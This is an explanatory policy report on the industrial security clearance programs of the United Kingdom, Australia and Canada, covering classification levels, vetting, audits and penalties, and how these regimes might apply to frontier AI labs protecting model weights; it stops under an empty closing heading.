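# Industrial security programs in the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and what they would mean for frontier AI labs

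## How governments clear private firms for classified work

Through an industrial security program, a government checks and supervises private firms that hold or use its classified material. In the United Kingdom, a firm obtains a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), long known as List X, which allows it to hold classified material on its own premises. Australia has the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), a membership scheme with four levels. Canada has the Contract Security Program (CSP), which screens firms and their staff for government contracts with security requirements. Canada also has the Controlled Goods Program (CGP), a registration scheme for anyone in the country who examines, possesses or transfers listed defence goods and technology.

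Governments designed these programs for their own contractors, chiefly in defence. More recently, AI security researchers have considered them as a possible model for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The largest of these labs are American, but one that opens an office in London, Sydney or Toronto and wants classified government work there has to go through the host country's program.

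### Why firms hold state secrets, and what officials check

Governments buy much of their equipment and expertise from companies, and some of that work, such as building a radar, requires secret information. Commercial firms have long done a significant share of government work in Britain, and that share was still rising in 2018, when the government published *Industrial Security*, its guidance for departments that place classified contracts. Under that guidance, a department still owns classified information it gives to a contractor, and it owns and is responsible for any classified information the contractor generates under the contract. The department therefore needs some assurance that the contractor's premises are secure, even though it does not run them. Sharing clearances between departments also saves money, because a firm with contracts from several departments does not have to repeat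 the same expensive checks for each one.

Officials check the site, the people, the computer systems and the owners. At the site, a security adviser reviews the locks, the management structure and the procedures. Canada also grades the rooms, from an "operations zone" for the least sensitive material up to a "high security zone" for Top Secret. The people who will see the material undergo security vetting, a background investigation whose depth depends on the level of the material. Computer systems matter more each year because most secrets now exist as files. British policy calls for secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure at SECRET and above, while Canadian officials approve the electronic processing of sensitive information one contract at a time. Officials check the owners because a foreign parent company could direct the firm against the host country's interests, and the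 three countries differ a good deal in how they test for this.

### Classification levels

How closely officials examine a firm depends on how the government has classified the material. All three countries rank information mainly by the harm its disclosure would cause. The table draws on the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), the Australian Department of Defence's *Assessing Protecting Official Information Guide* (2025) and the Government of Canada's *Levels of security*.

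| Harm from compromise | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to moderate | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL: Sensitive; PROTECTED | Confidential |
| Serious | SECRET | SECRET | Secret |
| Exceptionally grave | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | Top Secret |
| Harm to a person or organisation, not to the nation | No separate scale | No separate scale | Protected A, B and C |

The rows match levels by how each country words the harm. These matches are not legal equivalents, which governments set in agreements with one another, and the top row is an especially loose match. The UK has no CONFIDENTIAL tier of its own, but a British firm needs an FSC to keep another country's CONFIDENTIAL material on its premises, just as it does for British SECRET. Australia's PROTECTED level covers some fairly large harms. The Australian Department of Defence's examples include disruption of one of its main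 functions and damage of $100 million to $10 billion to its assets or budget. The wider Australian policy behind these levels, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), changes every year. The Australian Government published the latest *PSPF Annual Release* on 1 July 2026.

Canada's Protected levels are separate from its classified levels. They cover information whose loss would injure an individual or an organisation, and at Protected C that injury could be "extremely grave". A file whose leak would put one person's life in danger might therefore be Protected C without being classified.

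British policy also ranks information by its likely attackers. At OFFICIAL, the Cabinet Office expects a broad range of them, from hacktivists to foreign intelligence services, and accepts protection that is "proportionate rather than guaranteed". SECRET controls must withstand targeted attacks by capable states and serious criminal groups. At TOP SECRET, the Cabinet Office assumes that advanced hostile states will make the material a priority and commit money and people to obtaining it over long periods, perhaps combining human agents with technical attacks. Some of the literature on AI labs also grades security by the attacker it should stop.

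### Clearing a firm and clearing a person

An FSC covers a company at a specific address, so a large British defence contractor may have several. Individuals go through security vetting. In the UK, everyone who works for government, including contractors, has a basic pre-employment check, which is enough for access to OFFICIAL material. Regular access to SECRET material requires a Security Check (SC), and regular access to TOP SECRET requires Developed Vetting (DV).

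A person can have clearance even if their employer has none. UK government guidance lets officials show SECRET papers to a contractor's vetted staff inside a government building, even if the contractor has no facility security clearance (FSC), provided that nothing secret goes back to the firm's own offices. It is also common for a site with an FSC to employ people without clearance, whom the firm must keep away from classified material.

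Canada splits clearance into more separate approvals than Britain does. Its lower grade of approval for firms, designated organization screening, covers Protected material, and its facility security clearance covers classified material as well. Either one alone only allows a firm to send screened employees to restricted sites elsewhere. To store documents at its own offices, the firm also needs a "document safeguarding capability", and to handle them on its own computers it needs yet another approval. A facility clearance therefore allows a British firm to keep classified material on its premises, but a Canadian firm with one may still need one or both of these further approvals.

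An AI lab could lend a ministry a few vetted engineers without clearing any of its own buildings. But to run a model on secret data in its own data centre, it would also need approval for the building and the computers.

### The United States program

All three countries exchange clearances with the United States, and the Canadian Commercial Corporation's guide for exporters, *How do I get security clearances for my employees?*, describes a Canadian government clearance as the same as an American one. The American scheme is the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which a presidential order established in 1993. Its rules are in a manual that the Department of Defense made into a federal regulation with its *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The list of sections in Counsel Stack's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*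 follows the familiar division, with separate sections on the firm's eligibility, its employees, foreign ownership and safeguarding. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Department of Defense and 35 other agencies, and its *National Industrial Security Program Oversight* page puts the number of cleared contractor facilities at about 12,500. DCSA is thinly spread across them. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA had some 470 staff and $160 million for the program in fiscal year 2025 and carried out over 4,600 security reviews, a little more than one for every three facilities. It recorded 815 violations, meaning failures to follow the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information.

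### Model weights and the defence-contractor template

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that encode what it can do. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that they are the product of everything a lab has spent on data, computing power and research. By the estimates it cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids that spending and needs only the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the weights, and enough computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The lab can neither restrict nor monitor what the model does on the thief's own machines.

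RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. A state might have larger plans for a stolen model than a private thief would. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. Weights are difficult to copy unnoticed because the files run to terabytes, but an engineer can memorise a model's architecture.

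RAND's report also set out five security levels for model weights, which most later work uses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them by what a system at each level can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies at SL4, and most of those agencies' top-priority operations at SL5.

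At least one AI developer has tied its safety commitments to this scale. In the framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, the developer recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate part of AI research, but adds that the whole frontier field must adopt this level together. The developer aligned itself with RAND's goals and principles but not with the concrete measures RAND listed, which leaves it considerable discretion.

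RAND has since extended the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposes five parallel levels for the methods and know-how behind a model, which a person can give away in a short conversation. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, an old practice in classified work that ensures few people ever hold the complete insight. The top level of the original scale, SL5, now has a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

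Defence contractors have longer experience than any other private firms of guarding against foreign intelligence services under government supervision. This is the main reason writers on AI security look to them. These writers also argue that labs will not do enough if left alone. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report on weights, gives two reasons for this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A lab bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of its systems would do, and a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not.

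Some of the resulting proposals are sweeping. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compares labs working towards advanced general AI to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs, and argues that disclosure rules are far from sufficient for them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for the U.S. government to treat lab security as its own national security responsibility.

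Other proposals borrow a single tool. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that frontier labs adopt the "technology control plans" that defence contractors use to set out who may see what. Contractors write these plans because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships for voluntary threat detection to labs and data centres that hold frontier weights. US policy has moved in this direction. A presidential memo of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

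Industrial security programs have one large defect as a template for frontier AI labs. They protect the government's secrets while a firm holds them, whereas model weights are the firm's own property and usually no government has classified them. The American manual covers classified information that contractors receive or develop. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual effective August 13, 2020* (2020) covers government information that a firm receives or produces under a government contract. British classification policy applies to what people create or handle in their work for government.

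A lab that trains a model with its own money, for its own customers, does none of these things. On a plain reading, a lab could hold an FSC for a locked room in London where six vetted engineers work for a ministry, and the clearance would impose no requirements on the servers next door that store its most valuable model. This would probably change if the ministry paid the lab to train a model on secret material, because British departments own the classified information that contractors generate for them.

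*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion after studying the NISP and other American compliance regimes. It concludes that such schemes exist to let the government extend its own operations safely into private firms, not to correct market failures. The two causes Nevo gives for weak lab security are both market failures, so copying the contractor model would mean using it for a purpose it has not served before.

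Labs could instead set up a private version of the government's system. Thiergart and colleagues take the American construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence material and replace "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", their term for the most capable models and related secrets. In their version, the lab's chief security officer approves the facility, and the lab's own vetting replaces a government clearance. They call this vetting the strongest approximation that a private company can feasibly manage, but leave open whether it would be enough without government help. One reason to doubt that it would be is that an employer cannot search an intelligence service's files.

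Mitch and colleagues consider having the US government supply that help directly by clearing lab employees in sensitive roles who have no federal contract, on the ground that their work is of national interest. Only US citizens would qualify, which is awkward for a field that relies heavily on foreign-born researchers. The rule would also exclude any British, Australian or Canadian employee of an American lab who was not also a US citizen. As a lighter alternative, they raise the possibility of a government background check without a formal clearance. This might be open to foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority.

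## United Kingdom: Facility Security Clearance, formerly List X

A company in Britain can obtain an FSC only if it is doing or bidding for classified work that involves keeping material classified British SECRET or above, or foreign CONFIDENTIAL or above, on its own premises. The rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024), which reached version 1.4 in March of that year. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010) page, which lists security instructions to industry, still included the 2023 notice on this policy when last updated on 2 December 2026.

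The older name, List X, dates from the 1930s and referred to a list of approved contractors. By the 1980s the list held about 2,000 firms, and MI5, the domestic security service, oversaw their security. UK government guidance from 2018 still used "List X" as the main term and gave FSC as an alternative. The Ministry of Defence adopted FSC in its 2023 policy. Its *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page now describes List X as the former name, though it still offers a form for opening a "ListXtranet" account.

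Each government department clears and supervises its own suppliers. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), an office of the Ministry of Defence, does this for defence contracts. It also keeps the database of cleared sites and assigns most of its advisers by region. The ministry could supervise contractors on behalf of other departments until the government removed that option in 2010, so a firm with a secret contract from the Home Office would now answer to Home Office security officials. All departments follow the same baseline government security standard, GovS 007, which the defence policy supplements.

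### From first talks to clearance

A firm cannot apply for clearance itself, so the contracting authority, the body that will place the contract, starts the process. Officials tell possible suppliers, at least provisionally, which parts of the work will be classified, so that each firm can estimate the cost of security. They may disclose a limited amount of secret information in these talks, but vetted staff from an uncleared firm must come to the authority's premises to see it.

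The next step depends on when the firm will first have to hold secret material. If bidders need to hold it to prepare their bids, an uncleared bidder must first get a provisional FSC. ISAC asks other organisations about the company, and the authority arranges checks on the people who will work on the bid. A physical inspection is optional at this stage, and its standard depends on how much risk the authority will accept. If the secret material will arrive only after the contract starts, a firm may bid without clearance but must get it before the authority will sign.

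Officials are not allowed to favour bidders that already have a clearance, because that would risk a legal challenge. Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory, follows the same rule. When an uncleared supplier wins, Dstl begins sponsoring a clearance for the site where the supplier will do the work. In principle, a newcomer such as an AI lab can therefore compete with an established defence firm, although the established firm may be able to start sooner.

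Once an uncleared or provisionally cleared supplier wins a contract, it fills in the Government Industry Security Assurance (GISA) form. ISAC then asks other organisations, which the current policy does not name, about the firm's competence and reliability. In 2018 the UK government listed MI5, the export control authority and HM Revenue and Customs, along with financial checks. It also warned firms with foreign owners or directors that officials might consult the security authorities of the countries concerned, which could delay approval.

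ISAC also appoints a security adviser, who reviews the site and tells the firm what it must improve. The government charges nothing for the clearance, but the firm pays for the improvements. Once they are in place, ISAC confirms the clearance to the firm in writing and informs the local police Special Branch and counter-terrorism security advisers.

If the enquiries raise concerns about the company or its directors, ISAC weighs the risk and records the reasons for its decision. National security may prevent it from sharing those reasons with the company. If ISAC refuses clearance, the contracting authority either turns to another bidder or reruns the tender.

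Under the 2018 List X rules, a supplier could win a contract with provisional status, and the adviser reviewed the site afterwards. Now the site must have full clearance first. This protects the government from signing with a contractor that then fails its inspection, but the chosen supplier may have to alter its building before it has a contract. The invitation to tender should describe the necessary controls clearly enough for bidders to include the cost in their price. A supplier that ISAC later refuses would presumably have to absorb whatever it had already spent.

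After signature, and before any secret work begins, the adviser returns to brief the firm's responsible director and its security controller. The adviser also assesses the site's risks, which can lead to further requirements such as new barriers, detection systems or structural changes. ISAC then visits every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. Any change in the firm's ownership or executive board triggers the company checks again.

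When the contract ends and the firm has no other need for classified material on site, the contracting authority makes sure the firm returns or destroys the material. According to guidance republished in 2019 by techUK, a technology trade association, the clearance then became inactive, but the firm could revive it within a year if its structure and premises had not materially changed. The 2024 policy does not mention revival.

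### The security aspects letter

An FSC establishes that a site is fit to hold secrets. The contracting authority uses a security aspects letter to tell the firm which parts of its work are secret. Under the Ministry of Defence notice *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (June 2026), a supplier generally needs a letter whenever part of a tender or contract is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. (OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marks the more sensitive information within the OFFICIAL tier.) The main exception is for suppliers that see classified material only on the ministry's premises.

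The main part of the letter is a table that lists each aspect of the work beside its classification. The firm must sign to accept the letter before work begins, and the authority must review it at least once a year and whenever the contract changes. A firm that thinks a classification is wrong may query it, and the ministry promises that doing so will not harm the firm's interests.

The notice gives the example of a radio transmitter that is not itself classified but operates on a SECRET frequency. While the firm is making and storing the parts, it needs to protect only those from which someone could deduce the frequency. Once assembled, the whole transmitter becomes SECRET. A department that paid a lab to adapt an AI model using secret data would similarly have to decide which of the training data, the adapted weights and the model's answers were classified. The weights would probably be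 the hardest to classify, because it is difficult to know what someone could extract from them.

The Ministry of Defence also describes the letter as the legal instrument for prosecuting a UK contractor under the Official Secrets Act. Contracts at SECRET or above contain a standard clause, DEFCON 659A, which binds the firm to GovS 007. Another clause, DEFCON 658, covers cyber security, and suppliers can use Defence Cyber Certification as evidence that they meet its requirements. A supplier that wants to pass classified work to another company may need permission through the procedure in the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026). The supplier then becomes the contracting authority for that work and issues its own security aspects letter.

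One condition attached to the June 2026 notice requires British defence suppliers to have the ministry's Directorate of Security and Resilience formally grade certain self-funded projects. The condition covers variants of standard defence equipment, products that depend on expertise or technology from defence contracts, and "equipment of defence importance" that does not derive from such contracts.

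This is a partial exception to the general pattern that a firm's own property falls outside the program. The notice does not mention AI, and a general-purpose AI model trained for commercial customers is not obviously defence equipment. But a lab that was already a defence supplier and built a military targeting model with its own money would find it harder to argue that the condition did not apply.

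### Security staff and vetting

A cleared firm must give named people responsibility for security. The policy sets out four roles that every firm needs.

| Role | Main duties | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Board-level contact | Takes responsibility for security on the board; approves the firm's security instructions; reports changes of ownership | British, or dual national with British nationality |
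| Facility security controller | Manages security at the site from day to day; trains staff; reports breaches | British, or dual national with British nationality |
| Personnel security controller | Decides which employees to put forward for vetting; keeps the record of clearances | British, or dual national with British nationality |
| Cyber security officer | Reviews compliance with cyber rules; manages cyber incidents | None stated |

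Restrictions may apply to dual nationals. Holders of the first three roles must also pass security vetting, and ISAC sponsors the controllers' clearances. One person may be both facility and personnel security controller, which helps small firms, but a large supplier must have a full-time facility security controller. Firms that hold cryptographic equipment or atomic information need additional officers for each. The board-level contact and the security staff must attend ISAC's briefings for the firm to gain or keep its clearance.

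A foreign company's London office would therefore need at least one British director and a British security controller. A separate rule requires at least half the board to be British nationals living in the UK. Under the policy, the board-level contact should be senior enough to force improvements when standards slip, so a director with no influence over the parent company's engineers or budget might struggle in the role.

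Any defence supplier that has an FSC, or is going through the process of getting one, must also obtain Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), which ISAC also runs. Unlike an FSC, which applies to a site, IPSA applies to the whole company and concerns how it manages staff vetting. An early Ministry of Defence notice called IPSA "List V". A firm can have IPSA without an FSC, which might suit a lab that only lends vetted engineers to the ministry.

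### Working at a cleared site

Because the clearance belongs to a site, a company that moves to a new building needs a new clearance before it can move its secret material there. It must also tell the contracting authority and ISAC if it plans to close a cleared site or move classified work from one cleared site to another. Clearing only the site lets the rest of the company carry on much as before. Even within one building, a company may use some areas for classified work and others for ordinary business, as long as it keeps uncleared visitors out of the classified areas.

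Foreign nationals who need to see classified material at a cleared site must send the Ministry of Defence a visit request through their own country's security authority or its embassy in London, normally 20 working days in advance. This includes visitors from a foreign parent company, so even a senior American researcher from the San Francisco office would have to go through this process before joining the London team's secret project.

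The fact that a firm has an FSC is itself OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The firm may tell only government staff and other cleared suppliers, and it may not mention the clearance in job advertisements, publicity or exhibition material. The Ministry of Defence reasons that publicity would draw attention to what the site holds and so increase the threat to the site. A firm also needs the contracting authority's approval to apply for a King's Award for Enterprise, a national business prize, if the application has security implications.

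This secrecy would limit an FSC's use as a public safety standard for AI labs. A lab could not tell customers or investors that its London office had passed, and journalists and researchers would have no public register to check. The clearance would mainly reassure British officials and other cleared suppliers, who could know about it.

A firm's own facility security controller may approve remote work on material up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. At SECRET and above, remote work needs prior written consent from the ISAC adviser, and the ministry seldom allows it. This could be one of the more disruptive rules for a software company, since engineers used to working from anywhere would have to come to the cleared site for that work.

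Much of the policy seems to be written for factories. Its closing pages explain how to prepare for foreign inspectors checking compliance with arms control treaties, sometimes with only five hours' notice. They advise firms to assume that each inspection team under the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty includes at least one intelligence officer, and to drape secret machinery to hide its shape. The cyber security officer's duties take up only one short paragraph. The detailed rules for computers are in other documents, so a lab could not learn from this policy alone how to secure a cluster of AI chips.

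The supplier's board of directors is responsible under the contract for protecting the government's material, although the facility security controller does the daily work. The board chooses how to meet the requirements, as long as the result satisfies GovS 007, and ISAC advises on whether the controls are adequate. According to the policy, firms can also use the same controls to protect their own technology and expertise, which for an AI lab could include its model weights.

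### Penalties for security failures

A supplier must immediately report any loss or compromise of classified defence material to the contracting authority and to the ministry's Warning, Advice and Reporting Point for the defence industry. The facility security controller must make sure the firm investigates fully, records the result in a register of breaches and sends the authority a report on the damage.

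A firm that breaks its security obligations may face financial penalties under the contract. The authority can also terminate the contract, in which case both ISAC and the Cabinet Office's security secretariat must be told. The firm can also lose its FSC, and then it can't do any work at that site that requires secret material. Because the clearance was never public, customers and investors might not find out about the loss.

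Serious breaches can lead to prosecution under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act 2023. The Ministry of Defence's *The National Security Act 2023* (2024) explains to suppliers that Parliament passed the newer act in response to hostile activity by foreign states. In its warning to boards about lapses, the UK government's *Security Requirements for List X Contractors* (2014) mentioned no sanction more severe than removal from List X. Contractors could already be prosecuted under the older secrecy laws at that time, although the warning was less blunt than the current one.

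A supplier's security obligations take legal effect only when the contracting authority has notified it of them in writing. For material at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, the authority does this through a security aspects letter. The theft of a lab's commercial model would therefore probably not expose the lab to any of these penalties unless a letter or a formal grading covered that model.

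## Australia: the Defence Industry Security Program

Australian firms obtain clearance by becoming members of the Defence Industry Security Program. An Australian firm can apply for itself, unlike a British one. Since a reform in 2019, it has not needed a Defence contract first, according to Defence Connect's *Defence Industry Security Program to support response to security challenges*. One membership covers the whole company, whereas Britain clears each site separately. The Department of Defence accredits particular buildings and networks under that membership.

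The program's main rules are in Control 16.1 of the Defence Security Principles Framework, the Australian Department of Defence's security rulebook. The department's *Defence Industry Security Program* contains the control and its Annex A, both dated 29 January 2026. The January revision mainly changed who may read them. The last substantive revision was in September 2024, when the department raised the cyber standard and updated the list of firms that must join. The Assistant Secretary Defence Industry Security decides who gains or loses membership.

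The program had over 1,400 members in August 2025 and was expected to reach 2,000 that year, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program Membership Program* (2025). The department's *Industry Engagement Update June 2026 Edition* (2026) cites official statistics showing 5,165 businesses in the defence industry in 2024–25, so most were probably outside the program.

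### Levels and domains

Each of the four membership levels corresponds to a classification. Members must meet requirements for governance, personnel, physical security, and information and cyber security. The table gives the main differences between levels. Baseline, Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) and Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) are successively deeper background checks by the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency.

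| Level | Highest classification | Security officer's minimum clearance | Clearances the firm may sponsor | Premises and computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Baseline | None | Written access controls for buildings; basic cyber standard on systems used to correspond with Defence |
| 1 | PROTECTED | NV1 | Baseline | At least one site and one system accredited for PROTECTED |
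| 2 | SECRET | NV1 | Up to NV1 | At least one site and one network accredited for SECRET |
| 3 | TOP SECRET | NV2 | Up to NV2 | At least one site and one network accredited for TOP SECRET |

Governance covers the firm's security policies, training, risk assessments and registers. At Level 3, a very senior official or military officer must also endorse the firm's plans before it can get accreditation for a TOP SECRET network or for a room that holds the most sensitive intelligence.

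A firm may hold a different level in each domain. In its guidance on choosing levels, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) asks whether the firm needs to sponsor clearances, keep classified material on its premises, or keep it on its networks. The governance level must match the highest of the other three, so a firm cannot take on SECRET work with an Entry-level security organisation.

A lab that only wanted to lend vetted engineers to the department could therefore hold Level 2 for governance and personnel, and Entry level for its buildings and computers. This is roughly what a British firm gets from Industry Personnel Security Assurance without a Facility Security Clearance. A company described as "a Level 2 member" may therefore have no premises approved to store a SECRET document, so a contract manager has to check a member's level in every domain before hiring it.

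### Which firms must join

Under Control 16.1, a firm must be a member if it:

- needs access to information or assets classified PROTECTED or above;
- supplies, maintains, stores or transports weapons or explosive ordnance;
- provides security services for Defence bases or facilities;
- belongs to the Australian side of the "approved community" under the Australia–US Defence Trade Cooperation Treaty, whose members can exchange controlled goods without an export licence; or
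- has a Defence contract that requires membership.

The Department of Defence's current eligibility page has a shorter list that omits the treaty community, but the control still includes it. AI labs would most likely join the program through the first or last of these. Contract managers must state in the tender documents whether the work requires membership, and at what level. The control also allows for the possibility that the government may make membership a condition of approving a foreign investment, which could affect a lab that bought an Australian defence software company.

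There are two exceptions. A firm does not need membership if its staff handle classified material only inside Defence facilities, on Defence's own computers and networks. A foreign firm also does not need it if Australia recognises the firm's accreditation under a security agreement with its home government. An overseas company cannot join the program, so the two governments have to verify its clearance between themselves.

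An American lab that already had a facility clearance at home might therefore work on a classified Australian contract without a subsidiary in Sydney. If a lab had no American clearance, the US government would have nothing to confirm. Some foreign companies instead start as subcontractors to a large Australian defence firm (Brennan and Dorman 2026, *DISP membership*), but a subcontractor that handles classified material still faces the same clearance test as its prime contractor.

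### How a firm applies

An applicant must be solvent and have an Australian business or company number. It also needs a Chief Security Officer and at least one Security Officer. Both must be able to pass vetting at the level the firm wants, which in practice means they must be Australian citizens. The Chief Security Officer must be a director or senior executive who can change policy and direct resources to security. The Security Officer manages day-to-day security. One person may do both jobs.

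The firm applies through an online portal, using a form with nine sections. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the firm has 60 business days to finish the form once it starts, and must now upload all the mandatory documents before submitting. The Security Officer fills in the form, and the Chief Security Officer reviews and declares it. The portal keeps these tasks separate, though this means little when the same person does both. Since June 2026, firms have been able to name an acting Chief Security Officer.

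Officials then vet the security staff, check for foreign ownership, control or influence, and assess the firm's computer systems. Applicants at every level also undergo an Entry Level Assessment, which consists of a review of the firm's security documents, a telephone interview and a cyber questionnaire. The security officers must take a training course, and officials interview them to confirm they understand their obligations. Higher levels may also require accreditation of a building or network.

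The department may consider an applicant's reliance on international supply chains, its past business with states whose interests conflict with those of Australia or its allies, and anything else it finds relevant. It may refuse a firm that meets the technical standards if membership would not be in the national interest. A lab that sells worldwide and depends on imported chips would probably have to answer more questions than a local engineering firm.

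A successful applicant receives a membership certificate. Defence charges no fee, but the firm pays for whatever it needs to meet the standard. In 2025 Defence was offering small and medium businesses security grants of $10,000 to $100,000. It said membership applications usually took 90 to 180 days to process, but has since acknowledged a backlog. It gives priority to firms that have Defence contracts, are bidding for them, support the supply chain or fit a government priority, so a lab that applied only to be ready for future work might wait longer.

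Control 16.1 requires a firm to show that it meets the standards for its chosen membership levels before it can join. In practice, the department has relaxed this for cyber security. All members have to reach Maturity Level 2 of the Essential Eight, a set of basic cyber defences. Under a conditional pathway, an applicant can now join before it has finished its plan for reaching that level. This shortens the queue, but some new members will have known gaps in their defences. The government intends to retire the Essential Eight by mid-2028, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*.

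### What members must do

*Requirements of a DISP Member*, an August 2026 factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence, sets out members' continuing duties. Each year a member firm submits an Annual Security Report attesting to its own compliance. During the year it should check that compliance, for example by comparing its list of cleared positions with its records of who has joined and left.

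According to the factsheet, a board or equivalent body "comprised of Australian citizens" must agree to the report before the firm submits it. The department cites a paragraph of Control 16.1 for this, but that paragraph requires only that "the executive (Board equivalent)" agree and does not mention citizenship. A US-owned lab's Sydney subsidiary might well have American executives on its board. Under the factsheet's wording, the lab would have to replace them or perhaps set up a separate committee of Australians to approve the report. The equivalent British rule applies to only half the board.

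Members must also run an insider threat program to detect and deal with staff who might leak, steal or sabotage. They can scale the program to their size and risks, but they must at least make someone accountable for it, raise awareness among staff, give staff a clear way to report concerns, and connect the program to their personnel security, incident reporting and risk management. Annex A requires such arrangements and training even at Entry level, so the duty covers firms that hold nothing classified.

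This may be one of the more useful parts of DISP for AI labs, because an employee with legitimate access to model weights may not need to hack anything to steal them. But the required awareness activities cover only people who have clearances or do Defence work, so a lab could meet that minimum without including the researchers who have access to its commercial models.

A firm must report a security incident within 24 hours of when it happens or becomes known. It must also tell the department about changes in ownership, senior executives, finances, foreign partnerships and international supply chains, and about major changes to its network. It has 14 days to report a new Chief Security Officer or Security Officer, or 14 business days as the control is worded. A fast-growing AI company that raised money often and rebuilt its computer systems every few months would file these reports regularly.

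The Australian Department of Defence also requires firms to keep a register of contacts with foreign nationals, "official and unofficial", and of overseas travel by cleared staff. Firms must report when they engage foreign nationals. These duties make sense for a local manufacturer that rarely deals with foreigners. But an engineer in the Sydney office of an American lab might speak to a dozen foreign colleagues in a morning, so the lab would probably need to agree with officials on which contacts to record.

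### Where Defence data may be stored

The factsheet also has a data sovereignty rule that bars members from storing or processing Defence data in jurisdictions where foreign governments have "mechanisms to access information". Most governments can legally compel companies on their territory to hand over data, so the rule, read literally, would keep almost all Defence data in Australia.

The rule covers processing as well as storage, so it would affect where a lab could run its models. If a Defence employee pasted a sensitive document into a model running in Virginia, servers in the United States would process it, even if the lab kept no copy. To comply, the lab would have to run the model in an Australian data centre, where it would also have to protect a copy of the model's weights.

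A US-owned lab that keeps its data in Australia might still raise concerns, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require an American provider to produce data that it controls abroad. The Australian rule refers to the jurisdiction where a firm keeps the data, and the factsheet does not address a foreign parent's legal obligations. Officials could ask the lab for further safeguards, such as encryption keys that only its Australian subsidiary holds.

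The rule protects the department's information, including what contractors develop for it, so a lab's own commercial models would normally fall outside it. Weights that a lab adapted for Defence under contract would be harder to classify, as in Britain.

Each applicant and member must have a shared email address in the form DISP@ followed by the company's domain, and must host that email system in Australia. The department does not accept webmail services such as Google's and Yahoo's. A lab whose corporate email runs on servers overseas could set up a separate Australian system for this address.

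A separate system might also reduce the lab's other obligations. At Entry level, the Essential Eight requirement applies to the corporate systems a firm uses to correspond with Defence. If the lab kept that correspondence on a small, isolated network, the requirement would arguably not apply to its training clusters.

### Audits, sanctions and appeals

The Australian Department of Defence selects members for audit according to risk. In a desktop audit, officials repeat the steps of the Entry Level Assessment. In a deep-dive audit, they also visit the site, inspect its registers and interview people from security, human resources and IT. Defence describes these audits as collaborative, and it shows the member a draft report for comment. Members must carry out the recommendations within an agreed timeframe.

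Control 16.1 does not require audits at set intervals, whereas British advisers visit every cleared site on a fixed schedule. A low-risk Australian member might submit its annual reports for years with little outside checking. The Australian approach lets officials concentrate on the firms that worry them most, but its value depends on how well they identify those firms in advance.

If a member fails to meet its DISP obligations, officials first try to resolve the problem informally. They can then give formal advice, order specific fixes or require extra reporting, and after that limit, downgrade, suspend or terminate the membership. Defence can also treat the failure as a breach of contract. Brennan and Dorman explain that DISP duties generally bind suppliers through their contracts, which require them to obtain accreditation and keep it for the length of the contract. A firm that loses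 its membership may therefore lose its existing contracts as well as the chance to win new ones. It can no longer hold or receive classified material, or sponsor anyone's clearance.

The firm has a right to reply in writing before the department makes an adverse decision. Afterwards it can ask for a review, and if that fails it can go to the Commonwealth Ombudsman or the courts.

Membership is also less secret than a British FSC. A member can ask Defence for permission to use DISP branding, so a lab might be able to tell commercial customers that it had joined. But Entry-level membership would be very weak evidence that its models were secure.

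### From Entry level to a SECRET contract

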